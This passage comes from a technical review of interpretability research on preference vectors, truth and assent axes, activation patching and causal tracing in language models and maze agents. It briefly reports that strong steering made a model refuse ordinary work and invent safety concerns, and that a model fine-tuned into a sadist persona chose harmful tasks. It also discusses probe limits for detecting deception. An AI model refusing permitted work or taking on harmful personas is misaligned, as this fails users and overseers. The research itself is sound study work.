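Even in Gemma, the vector does not seem necessary for the model's choices. When Gilg and colleagues removed its direction from the activations at every token, the model's usual choice stayed the same in 98 to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75 to 96% the same. Their simplest explanation is that the model spreads the computation over many other directions. They also repeatedly removed the probe's direction and fitted a new probe, as in amnesic probing. The later probes, each at right angles to the earlier ones, predicted preferences on familiar topics almost as well as the first. Only the first did well on omitted topics, which is some evidence that its direction is special. But for preferences that shifted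 with the persona, the second direction did nearly as well, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58 for the first.

### Where the choice ends up

The best layers for reading and for steering also differ. The probe was most accurate at layers 26 to 35, while steering worked at layers 17 to 26, with a peak at 23. Steering above layer 35 had almost no effect, even though the preference was still easy to read there. Probe directions from the first 17 layers are also nearly at right angles to those from layer 29 onwards. The "preference vector" that steers the model is therefore different from the one that predicts best.

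An activation patching experiment suggests why. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma a pair of tasks in one order and then in the opposite order. They recorded the second run's activations at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message, and pasted them into the first run. Across 4,950 pairs, each tested in both orders, patching all layers together flipped the choice 57% of the time. When they patched one layer at a time, almost no choices flipped up to layer 24, more than half flipped at layers 28 to 34, and the effect was gone from layer 35. One interpretation is that the model evaluates the tasks at their own tokens in the earlier layers, gathers the result at the end of the message, and has finished using it by layer 35. If so, a probe can still read the result in later layers, where the model no longer uses it.

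It is less clear what the end-of-turn token stores. In a smaller set of cases where patching flipped 84% of choices, replacing both tasks in the receiving run with unrelated ones reduced this to 31%, while renaming the labels from A and B to 1 and 2 reduced it only to 75%. Gilg and colleagues infer that the token carries a signal for the position of the chosen task and a larger one for the task itself. The inference about the task signal seems doubtful. If the model prefers the same task in both orders, a signal for that task should not make it switch, whereas a signal for the position should. In any case, patching replaces the whole activation vector, so the experiment helps to locate a choice but does not show that the preference vector carries it.

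### Other personas

To test whether the probe works for personas other than the Assistant, Gilg and colleagues measured the preferences of sixteen candidates and picked six that differed widely, including a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian, the evil persona and Aura, an AI that claims to have experiences. A probe trained on one persona may predict another's choices because the two like similar things, so the researchers used the correlation between the two personas' utilities as the baseline. The probe beat this baseline in all 42 pairings of a training persona with a different test persona. The average correlation was about 0.44. The Assistant's probe also steered the choices of every persona the researchers tested.

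The probes' predictions still strongly reflected the persona used for training. In pairs that did not involve the Assistant, they correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and at only 0.43 with those of the persona they were supposed to predict. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71. In an earlier abstract, Gilg and colleagues called the preference representation "largely shared across personas". In the October 2026 revision, they write that some preference information transfers, which fits these numbers better.

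Probes transfer less reliably when the persona comes from training. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted to the standard model beat the baseline on all eleven versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to have different characters, although Gilg and colleagues picked the best layer for each version. They then fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples to make it a sadist, and it chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs. The Assistant's probe correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and a probe fitted to the sadist correlated with the Assistant's at 0.05. Noisy measurement can't fully explain these low correlations, because the sadist's probe correlated with the sadist's own utilities at 0.71. Fine-tuning may have created a partly separate preference structure. Larger models may also represent personas more separately, since the steering and transfer failures both occurred on Qwen.

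### Preference, obedience or role

Most of these tests change the model's preferences by giving it instructions, so the vector might encode how well a task fits the prompt. Gilg and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. With positive steering, the evil persona tends to choose whichever task they steer, including harmless ones. If steering made the model more obedient to the persona's prompt, it should push the choice towards the harmful task regardless of which task they steer. Steering also worked nearly as well after they moved the persona prompt to an earlier turn. The probability of choosing the steered task then ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 when the prompt and the tasks were in one message.

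The conflict prompts are further evidence, because the readout followed the model's choices even where the instructions did not determine them. For example, an instruction to love mathematics and hate cheese does not settle what to do with a mathematics problem about cheese. In open-ended requests with no persona, strong steering in either direction made the model refuse ordinary work. At the negative end it invented safety concerns, and at the positive end it treated the work as beneath it. Making the model more or less obedient would not produce this pattern.

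These results make a simple obedience signal unlikely, but the vector could still encode what the current role calls for. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar for truth in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, also on Gemma-3-27B. They fitted a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The readout reversed, so wrong answers scored as factual, and a direction for ethics reversed as well. They suggest that such directions may track the behaviour the model treats as correct, which normally agrees with the facts.

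They then added opposite-day examples to the training data to get a more robust direction. Even so, when they replayed a conversation in which an AI claims to be conscious, the readout reversed for questions about consciousness, while scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. In a scripted argument between two AIs, the readout swung back and forth as the model took each side. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. Representations of things other than preferences can therefore reverse too, and the reversal under an evil persona could be one case of a general tendency for representations to adjust to the role.

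*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that when a truth probe's training examples come only from contexts where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same, so the data cannot determine which of them the probe learns. Some probes fitted this way read the true answer at middle layers and the reverse at later ones. The paper recommends fitting truth probes on deceptive contexts too. The preference probe has a similar weakness, because Gilg and colleagues fitted it to the default Assistant, whose choices normally agree with what its role calls for.

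Testing whether a probe tracks the model's choice or what its role requires takes a case where the two differ. Suppose the operator orders the office assistant to give out home addresses on request, and it still refuses to give Ruth's. A low readout for disclosure would then match the assistant's choice, and a high one would match its orders.

### Good, true and agreed

The preference probe also distinguishes true statements from false ones, although it wasn't trained to. Gilg and colleagues tested it on about 500 statements of each kind, all of which the models could classify correctly. In Gemma, measured at the end of the user's message, true statements scored 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones. Under a persona described as a compulsive liar, they scored 1.84 lower. The facts were the same in both cases, so the probe cannot be tracking truth alone. The Assistant may prefer accurate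 statements and the liar false ones, or the probe's vector may encode whether the current persona would agree with a statement.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue for a single axis that covers both valence (how good or bad something is) and assent (agreement with a claim), which they call the Valence-Assent Axis. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to support or oppose 134 statements on social questions, chosen so that it supported about half. They took the axis to be the direction along which activations at the last token before the answer varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variance and correlated at 0.89 with the model's decision.

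Steering along this axis changed how positive the model judged news headlines to be. It also shifted choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana", so the axis does more than favour one answer slot. Lu and colleagues then derived two more axes, one from judgments of whether words were positive and one from statements about alphabetical order, such as "a" coming before "b". Items' positions on the original axis correlated with their positions on the word axis at 0.964 and on the alphabetical axis at 0.995.

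These correlations are less conclusive than they sound because they compare the positions of items, not the directions of the axes. The letter statements form two groups, true and false, and any two axes that separate the groups cleanly will correlate strongly. Suppose each axis puts the group averages ten within-group standard deviations apart, five on either side of the middle, and the scatter within the groups is unrelated between the axes. The separation between the groups then contributes $5^2 = 25$ units of variance and the scatter contributes 1, so the correlation is $25/26 \approx 0.96$. The steering results are better evidence for a common mechanism, and Lu and colleagues found similar effects in all eight models they tested.

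If the axis is real, "assent" is a better name for it than "truth". In smaller models, positions on the axis matched the model's own answers more closely than they matched the correct answers. When Lu and colleagues steered the model against the facts and asked it to reason before answering, it often produced reasons for the wrong answer. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by stating that "i" comes before "h".

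There is also evidence that models can represent what a role endorses separately from what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared false claims that people of a past era believed with other false claims, and found that a probe for this difference was nearly orthogonal to a truth probe.

Models partly confuse different kinds of goodness. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote sentences whose moral and grammatical quality varied independently. People's ratings of the two were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but Gemma 3 27B's ratings of grammar correlated at 0.40 with people's ratings of morality. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of the value of objects depended partly on whether the objects appeared in the background of good or bad deeds. Flipping the activations along a moral direction raised the correlation between its ratings and real prices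 from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. So a representation of moral goodness can change a model's answers about grammar or prices, though neither task involves choosing between outcomes. Cho and colleagues found the same overlap in the activations of base models.

Whether an axis of this sort could be a preference depends partly on how desires differ from beliefs. Philosophers often say that a belief should fit the world, while a desire aims to make the world fit it. On that view, a state that marks claims as true seems to be the wrong kind of state to be a preference. *Pleasure and Desire* rejects the contrast and argues that desires can be correct or incorrect just as beliefs can, because they represent the value of the available options. If so, a shared scale for "good" and "true" could still be part of a preference.

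A signal for preference would also have to rank competing options, which agreement with a statement does not do. When the office assistant reads the directory entry with Ruth's address, a signal for assent should be high because the entry is true, but a signal for preference should be low for giving the address to the user, because the assistant rejects that option. The steering experiments on Gemma suggest that the vector plays some role in preference, because it changed which of two tasks the model carried out, and neither task was a claim to agree with.

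Even if an axis ranks options, it would be only the scale on which the assistant compares them. The assistant's priority for privacy would be how much the harm to Ruth lowers disclosure on that scale, relative to how much the user's wish raises it. Steering along the axis moves the option directly, without the assistant weighing the harm against the wish. To test the priority, an experimenter has to change the information about Ruth inside the network and see whether the evaluation and the choice change with it.

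## Activation patching and causal use

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. The two runs can use prompts that differ in only one respect, so the method can test the effect of a specific piece of information, such as how private Ruth's address is.

### Three runs and a sweep

Suppose the office assistant receives two requests that differ only in what the user wants to know. One asks for Ruth's home address, and the assistant refuses. The other asks for her desk number, and the assistant gives it. The two phrases should have the same number of tokens, so that every other word has the same position in both prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

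1. Run the model on the clean prompt, here the request for the home address, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, here the request for the desk number, and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one and let the rest of the network continue from there.

Despite the name, there is nothing wrong with the corrupted prompt. To compare the outputs, the experimenter can use the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". Say it is +3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +1.5 after patching. The share of the gap that the patch restored is

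$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1.5 + 2}{3 + 2} = 70\%$$

A patch with no effect scores 0% and one that fully restores the clean output scores 100%. In this invented example, copying one vector was enough to make the assistant favour refusing a request for a desk number.

The experimenter then repeats the third run for every layer and position. Some results are guaranteed. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the changed words, so patching the residual stream there restores everything. After the last layer, the first word of the reply depends only on the last position, so patching that position also restores everything. The results in between are informative because they show which positions the information passes through and at which layers.

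A patch can also replace something smaller than the residual stream, such as the output of one attention head or a single neuron. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with the residual stream and narrowing down from there.

### Restoring a refusal and breaking one

Denoising copies activations from the clean home-address run into the corrupted desk-number run, to test whether they are sufficient to restore the refusal. Noising copies activations from the desk-number run into the home-address run, to test whether the original activations are necessary to maintain the refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric, and illustrate this with small logical circuits.

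Suppose two internal states, A and B, are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run. For instance, A might mark the information as private and B might mark Ruth as somebody other than the user. The results of patching A alone depend on how the network combines the two:

| Circuit | Denoising A | Noising A |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses only if A and B are both on | No effect, because B is still off | Breaks the refusal |
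| Refuses if either A or B is on | Restores the refusal | No effect, because B is still on |

Denoising one state at a time misses both inputs of an AND circuit, and noising one state at a time misses both inputs of an OR circuit. An experimenter who tried only noising could wrongly conclude that the assistant ignores privacy, because a second state kept the refusal in place. Gilg and colleagues' results for Gemma fit an OR circuit, since adding the preference vector changed the model's choices but removing it hardly did.

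*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compared three automated circuit-finding methods on three tasks. Circuits found by denoising alone reproduced the model's behaviour less well than those found by noising or by both together. Combining the two was clearly better than noising alone for only one method, which uses linear estimates of patching effects.

Denoising can also succeed on a component that only passes on a finished decision. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the combination. Denoising the neuron fully restores the answer because its saved value already reflects what the head copied. Similarly, patching a late state that encodes "refuse" would restore the assistant's refusal without showing how the model weighed Ruth's privacy.

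### What the two prompts have in common

Patching can only find activations that handle a difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda take the sentence "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from an Italian translation finds where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where it handles the landmark. Several contrasts are possible for the office assistant too:

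| What differs | Clean and corrupted prompts | What a successful patch locates |
|---|---|---|
| The value at stake | An earlier message from Ruth forbids sharing her address, or allows it | Information about Ruth's interests that affects the reply |
| The instruction | The operator asks for staff records to stay confidential, or to stay tidy | How the model follows the operator |
| The wording | The user asks for a "home address", or for the same thing in other words | Reactions to particular words |

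If the assistant refuses both wordings, there is no difference in behavior for patching to restore, but the pair is still useful as a control because swapping activations between the two should leave the refusal intact. No single pair perfectly isolates the value being tested. Ruth's message is itself a kind of instruction, so the experimenter needs further pairs that change the harm to her in other ways, such as a note in the directory that her address is already public.

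The choice of contrast limits what we can conclude from a recent study of generosity. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct play the Dictator Game, in which one player divides 100 units of money between itself and a stranger. Two prompts differed in one word, which made the player either generous or selfish. On average, the model gave away 49.1% in the generous role and 22.1% in the selfish one. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that differed between the roles, then patched the values of those features from one run into the other.

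Zhang and colleagues took 328 features that tended to be more active on tasks requiring multi-step reasoning and replaced their values in the generous player with those from the selfish player. This lowered the generous player's donations by 10.3 percentage points, over a third of the gap between the two roles. Patching the same number of features chosen at random from the unclassified candidates lowered donations by only 0.6 points. This is good evidence that the features affect how the model plays a generous or selfish character, but patching between the two roles does not explain why the model gave 46.4% when it had no role. Adding a vector built from these and similar features did change donations in the neutral prompt, so the features can affect the default behaviour, but they may not be what normally produces it.

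*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) deliberately uses a similar contrast. Its experiments keep the image of an unusually coloured object the same and vary whether the prompt calls for the colour in the image or the object's usual colour. Because the image doesn't change, patching finds components that determine which source of information the model uses, rather than components that detect colour.

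The donor can also be a different model. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), the patched model had learned contradictory biographies of the same people, and the activations came from a model trained on one consistent biography of each person. For the office assistant, the donor could be a copy from before post-training, given the same prompt, so that the patch would trace a difference made by training.

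Some researchers corrupt the prompt with random noise instead of different words. Zhang and Nanda advise against this because noise can create internal states that ordinary inputs would not produce.

### Measuring the change

The choice of measure can change the result considerably. If "Sorry" and "Sure" are the only possible replies, the invented logit differences of −2, +1.5 and +3 correspond to refusal probabilities of 12%, 82% and 95%. The patch therefore restored 70% of the gap in logits but 84% of the gap in probabilities, and it fully restored the preferred reply. A weaker patch that moved the logit difference from −2 to −0.5 would restore 30% of the gap in logits but would seem to have no effect if we measured only the preferred reply.

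Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because components add to the residual stream, and these additions translate fairly directly into additions to the logits. The effect on a probability depends much more on the starting point. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

A patch that damages the model can still score well on logit difference. The corrupted run favours "Sure", so damage that made both words equally unlikely would raise the logit difference from −2 to 0, which would look like a 40% restoration. *Test, then Route* (2026) guards against this by counting a change of answer only if the two permitted answers still have a combined probability of at least 0.30.

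A patch could also make the assistant refuse everything. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), which studies whether models take a constraint into account, sets a useful standard. A successful patch must shift the log-probability gap between the right answer and a tempting shortcut by more than 1 when the constraint applies, and by no more than 1 when it does not (a shift of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7). By the same reasoning, a patch that carries a concern for Ruth's privacy should not stop the assistant from giving out the address of the mayor's office.

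### Components that compensate

Noising a component can make it look less important than it is, because other components may compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation in that study was about 70%, so the output showed only 30% of the original effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures compensation by subtraction. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit difference, but replacing its output lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up about 0.3.

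It is natural to think of such components as backups that start working when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they were active all along, pushing in the opposite direction. They studied true/false judgments in four models, in each of which one or two neurons carried over half of the effect. Instead of simply deleting the signal in these neurons, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (the normal value) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the value from the opposite statement). Within this range, the contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

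$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

With invented values of own = 1 and $\gamma = -2$, the component contributes −1 in the normal run, so it opposes the correct answer. At $\lambda = 0$ it contributes +1. Its response to the main neurons is the same in both cases, even though it appears to have started compensating for them. Ahmad and colleagues found slopes reliably different from zero in 68 of 81 components, 52 of them negative. Lines they fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. They deliberately looked for components connected with words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

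If privacy works this way in the office assistant, disabling the state that represents harm to Ruth would also remove the opposition to that state. The refusal might then barely weaken, even though the state normally contributes a lot. The experimenter can check this by also patching the suspected counterweight to keep it at its original value.

### Following a path

Ordinary patching affects everything downstream of the patched component. It cannot distinguish a state A that affects the reply through another state B from one that affects the reply directly while B merely strengthens or weakens the result. Path patching can, because it lets only one chosen component receive the changed value. The residual stream is a sum, so if A normally writes $a$ and would write $a'$ in the other run, the experimenter can change B's input alone:

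$$x_B' = x_B - a + a'$$

All other components still receive $a$. For the office assistant, A could represent the harm to Ruth and B could be an evaluation of disclosure. If the harm affects the reply mainly through B, and the user's wish also reaches B, the network is doing something like comparing the harm with the wish. If the harm directly raises the logit of "Sorry", the mechanism looks more like a reflex.

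Simple sweeps, which patch one component at a time, can miss important parts of a circuit even when researchers already know what to look for. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. Earlier work had identified three main attention heads that copy the right name to the output. Patching one head at a time and measuring the logit difference detected only one of them. They conclude that finding the whole circuit also takes path patching and extensive manual inspection.

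### A cheaper approximation

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads requires 1,024 runs for each pair of prompts, and testing individual neurons can require hundreds of thousands. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output would change if each activation changed slightly. If a patch would change an activation $a$ by $\delta$, and $M$ is the measured output, then

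$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

Attribution patching treats the output as a linear function of the activation. Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the largest part of the resulting error is usually $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ describes how the gradient changes. For example, if a single activation changes by 1, with a gradient of 0.5 and a curvature of 3, the estimate is 0.5 but the true effect is about $0.5 + 1.5 = 2$. Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the patched component, so corrections based only on that component don't work.

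Zhang and Wang compared estimates from attribution patching with exact patching in fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five components that mattered most, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one head ranked seventh by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Even so, attribution patching found 95% of the 20 most important heads on that task, so it can be good enough for making a shortlist.

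They also propose calculating the curvature term to flag unreliable estimates and correct them. Correcting in five small steps reduced the error for GPT-2 on the names task from 18% to 3%, but on factual recall, errors fell only from 42–69% to 32–64%. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) measures a small sample exactly (256 neurons per layer in one version) and uses the errors in that sample to adjust the other estimates. Its tests include models with up to 32 billion parameters. When a claim about a priority depends on a few particular components, exact patches of those components are still worth running.

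### The maze and the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of patching to study a goal. It examined an agent, a network of 3.5 million parameters, that other researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the cheese was placed elsewhere after training, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

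Three distances partly predicted whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two separated, a formula using these distances was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to pursue cheese that was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the number of steps to it, although only the number of steps matters for an efficient route.

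About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By looking at them, Mini and colleagues identified eleven channels that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the donor maze, the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes separated changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The same-place condition is a control, since the walls differed in both cases. The results suggest that the channels affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, but also carry some other information.

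A further test gave weaker results. Mini and colleagues measured how much the probabilities of the agent's moves changed, averaged over every open square of 30 mazes. Replacing the eleven channels changed the probabilities by 1.26% when the donor's cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For eleven other channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Averaging over all squares probably dilutes the effect, because most squares in a maze offer no real choice between the cheese and the corner. Still, the small difference makes the 40% figure look less decisive.

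Mini and colleagues also edited the channels by hand. Setting one activation out of 32,768 to +5.5 often made the agent go towards the corresponding part of the maze, but not for every location. They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of taking each step along the path to the target. In mazes of one size, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

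Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit. Real cheese changes the image the agent sees, so it affects every part of the network that responds to cheese. The edits changed at most eleven channels, and the experimenters had removed the cheese from the mazes, so any other cheese detectors would have had nothing to detect. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese. The edits may also have poorly imitated the pattern that real cheese produces.

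Mini and colleagues could also influence the agent's pursuit of each destination separately. Subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference between activations with and without cheese, made the agent less likely to pursue the cheese, while adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made it more likely to go there. Doing both combined the effects. The reverse operations had little effect. Adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner vector did not make the agent avoid the corner. The researchers describe the network as pursuing several context-dependent goals, and these results support that description better than the idea that training gave it a single wrong goal.

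The eleven channels represent where the cheese is, not how much the agent "wants" it. When the experimenters copied in these channels' activations from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the agent ignored the cheese, as it often did with real cheese that far away. This suggests that a later part of the network uses the location to choose between the cheese and the corner. The priority would be in that later computation, which the study did not identify.

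### Later work on trained agents

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The researchers used probes to find representations of the agent's planned moves at individual squares, then added the probes' vectors to its activations. The agent took different routes, and its internal plan changed to match. For comparison, they also tried vectors from randomly initialised probes. This is good evidence that the agent uses the plan, but the experiment changed only how the agent pursued its goal, not the goal itself.

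In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which goals agents prefer. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a certain shape and colour. Most were trained in two stages, with a different target in each. Every agent then chose between two objects at a time, across all 276 pairs of 24 objects. One score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs, although training had never required the agents to choose between objects. Agents also continued to favour features of their first target after training on the second. Brown and Young examined only behaviour, but patching could test whether the networks contain anything like these scores.

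*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applies patching to robot systems in which a vision-language model supplies information to a separate module that generates movements. The experiments replace the inputs to selected parts of that module and measure how the robot's predicted path changes.

Patching a single layer has had much less effect in language model agents than in the maze network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on a text grid. They moved either the agent or the goal to change the correct move, then patched activations between the two versions. Patching any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 runs, even at the tokens for the squares that differed. Patching all layers together always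 changed it. In 144 control runs where the move should have stayed the same, it did. Arghal and colleagues infer that the network distributes the relevant information across layers.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model in a grid with a key and a locked door. A probe on activations from the last twelve tokens of the model's reasoning predicted fairly well how settled the model was on a move. Copying a small subspace of those activations from another run never produced the intended move, and copying all the activations at one layer did so in at most 20.8% of cases. However, the probe predicted how settled the model was, not which move it favoured, so the subspace may not have contained information about the move.

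Replacing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave 60 to 67% probability to the move that matched the reasoning and only 13 to 17% to the move that matched the prompt. Some patches applied after the model had finished reasoning may have failed because a patch at one layer or over a few tokens leaves the rest of the written reasoning in place, where the model can still read its original decision.

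## Causal tracing and the question of location

Arghal and colleagues' results for grid agents suggest that a choice may have no single location in a network. Researchers who look for such a location usually start from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language models. The paper explains it with the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease, so the drug affects the disease both directly and indirectly, with the aspirin as the mediator. In a network, the mediator can be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer.

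Let $Y(x, m)$ be the output when the input is $x$ and the experimenter sets the mediator to $m$, and let $M(x)$ be the value the mediator takes by itself on input $x$. When the input changes from $x_0$ to $x_1$, the total effect (TE), natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(x_1, M(x_1)) - Y(x_0, M(x_0))$$

$$\mathrm{NDE} = Y(x_1, M(x_0)) - Y(x_0, M(x_0))$$

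$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(x_0, M(x_1)) - Y(x_0, M(x_0))$$

The direct effect comes from a run with the new input and the mediator's old value. Denoising measures the indirect effect, which comes from a run with the old input and the mediator's new value.

In the invented example from the previous section, the logit difference was −2 when the user asked for Ruth's desk number and +3 when he asked for her home address, so the total effect is 5. Copying one state from the home-address run into the desk-number run raised the difference to +1.5, so the indirect effect is 3.5. Suppose that holding the same state at its desk-number value during the home-address request gives a difference of −0.5. The direct effect is then 1.5, and 70% of the total effect passes through the state.

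The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. In an OR circuit both are 5, and in an AND circuit both are 0. We can treat an indirect effect as a share of the total only if the mediator and the rest of the network make roughly separate contributions.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias, which is similar to a value-like priority but simpler. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a ratio of "he" to "she" of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which here is $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 93$. The total effect averaged 112 over many professions in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so training produced the effect.

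Another test used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", followed by either "was caring" or "was screaming". The mediators were the attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words. Changing ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all of them, and the six that mattered most were in the middle layers. The heads worked fairly independently, since the sum of their separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect in each of the five GPT-2 models.

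The results for neurons were different. About 4% of neurons were enough to match the full effect, but more than half of these were in the word embeddings and the first layer. The design partly guarantees this, because the two sentences differ only at the profession word. The separate effects of all the neurons added up to only 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. Some of this gap may come from using a ratio. If 1,000 neurons each raised the ratio by 0.4%, their effects would add up to 4, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 54. But Vig and colleagues report that their results also hold under other measures, so a search that changes one neuron at a time could miss most of a bias.

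The comparison with "man" also limits what the neuron results can show about stereotypes. A man is male by definition, so the mediators carry whatever the model infers about the person's gender, whether from a stereotype or from the word's meaning.

### Tracing a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing, a version of activation patching, to find where a model recalls facts. It uses the same three runs, except that the corrupted run keeps the original prompt and adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the noise usually lowers the probability of "Seattle". The third run repeats the noisy one but restores the activation saved from the clean run at one token and one layer.

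The indirect effect of the restored state is how much restoring it raises the probability of "Seattle". Meng and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer, initially 27%, by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of these points. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, which is expected because the model computes its prediction from them.

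The researchers then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention recovered 1.6. They also froze the MLPs at this token at their noisy values and restored an early state. Most of its effect disappeared, so the early state must work through the MLPs that follow. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts at the last token of a name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

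Individual facts do not always follow this pattern. The model relied on the token "Windows" to name the company behind Windows Media Player, and it seemed to rely mainly on "Madame" to name the place where Madame de Montesson died.

The results also depend on the noise. Meng and colleagues set its standard deviation to three times that of the embeddings. When the noise varied only as much as the embeddings, the total effect was too small to trace. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with a similar subject swapped in instead of noise, the peak in the middle MLPs was two to five times lower. They also found that restoring several layers together can exaggerate a peak, making it 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects.

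To see why noise might mislead, Zhang and Nanda looked at GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary. The heads that copy the right name normally put 58% of their attention on it. Under noise, they put 26% on that name and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention recovered the full logit difference after a word replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda do not dismiss results from noise, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. For the office assistant, though, noise on "home address" would remove everything the model represents about the phrase, so a trace could not separate privacy from the rest of the phrase's meaning.

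*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "causal tracing" as another name for activation patching, while *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as one application of patching, so a study that reports causal tracing may have used either noise or a second prompt.

### Editing the traced site

Meng and colleagues used their traces to decide where to change a model's weights. Their method, ROME, edits one MLP layer so that the model, for example, places the Space Needle in Paris. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the traces had found where the model stores facts.

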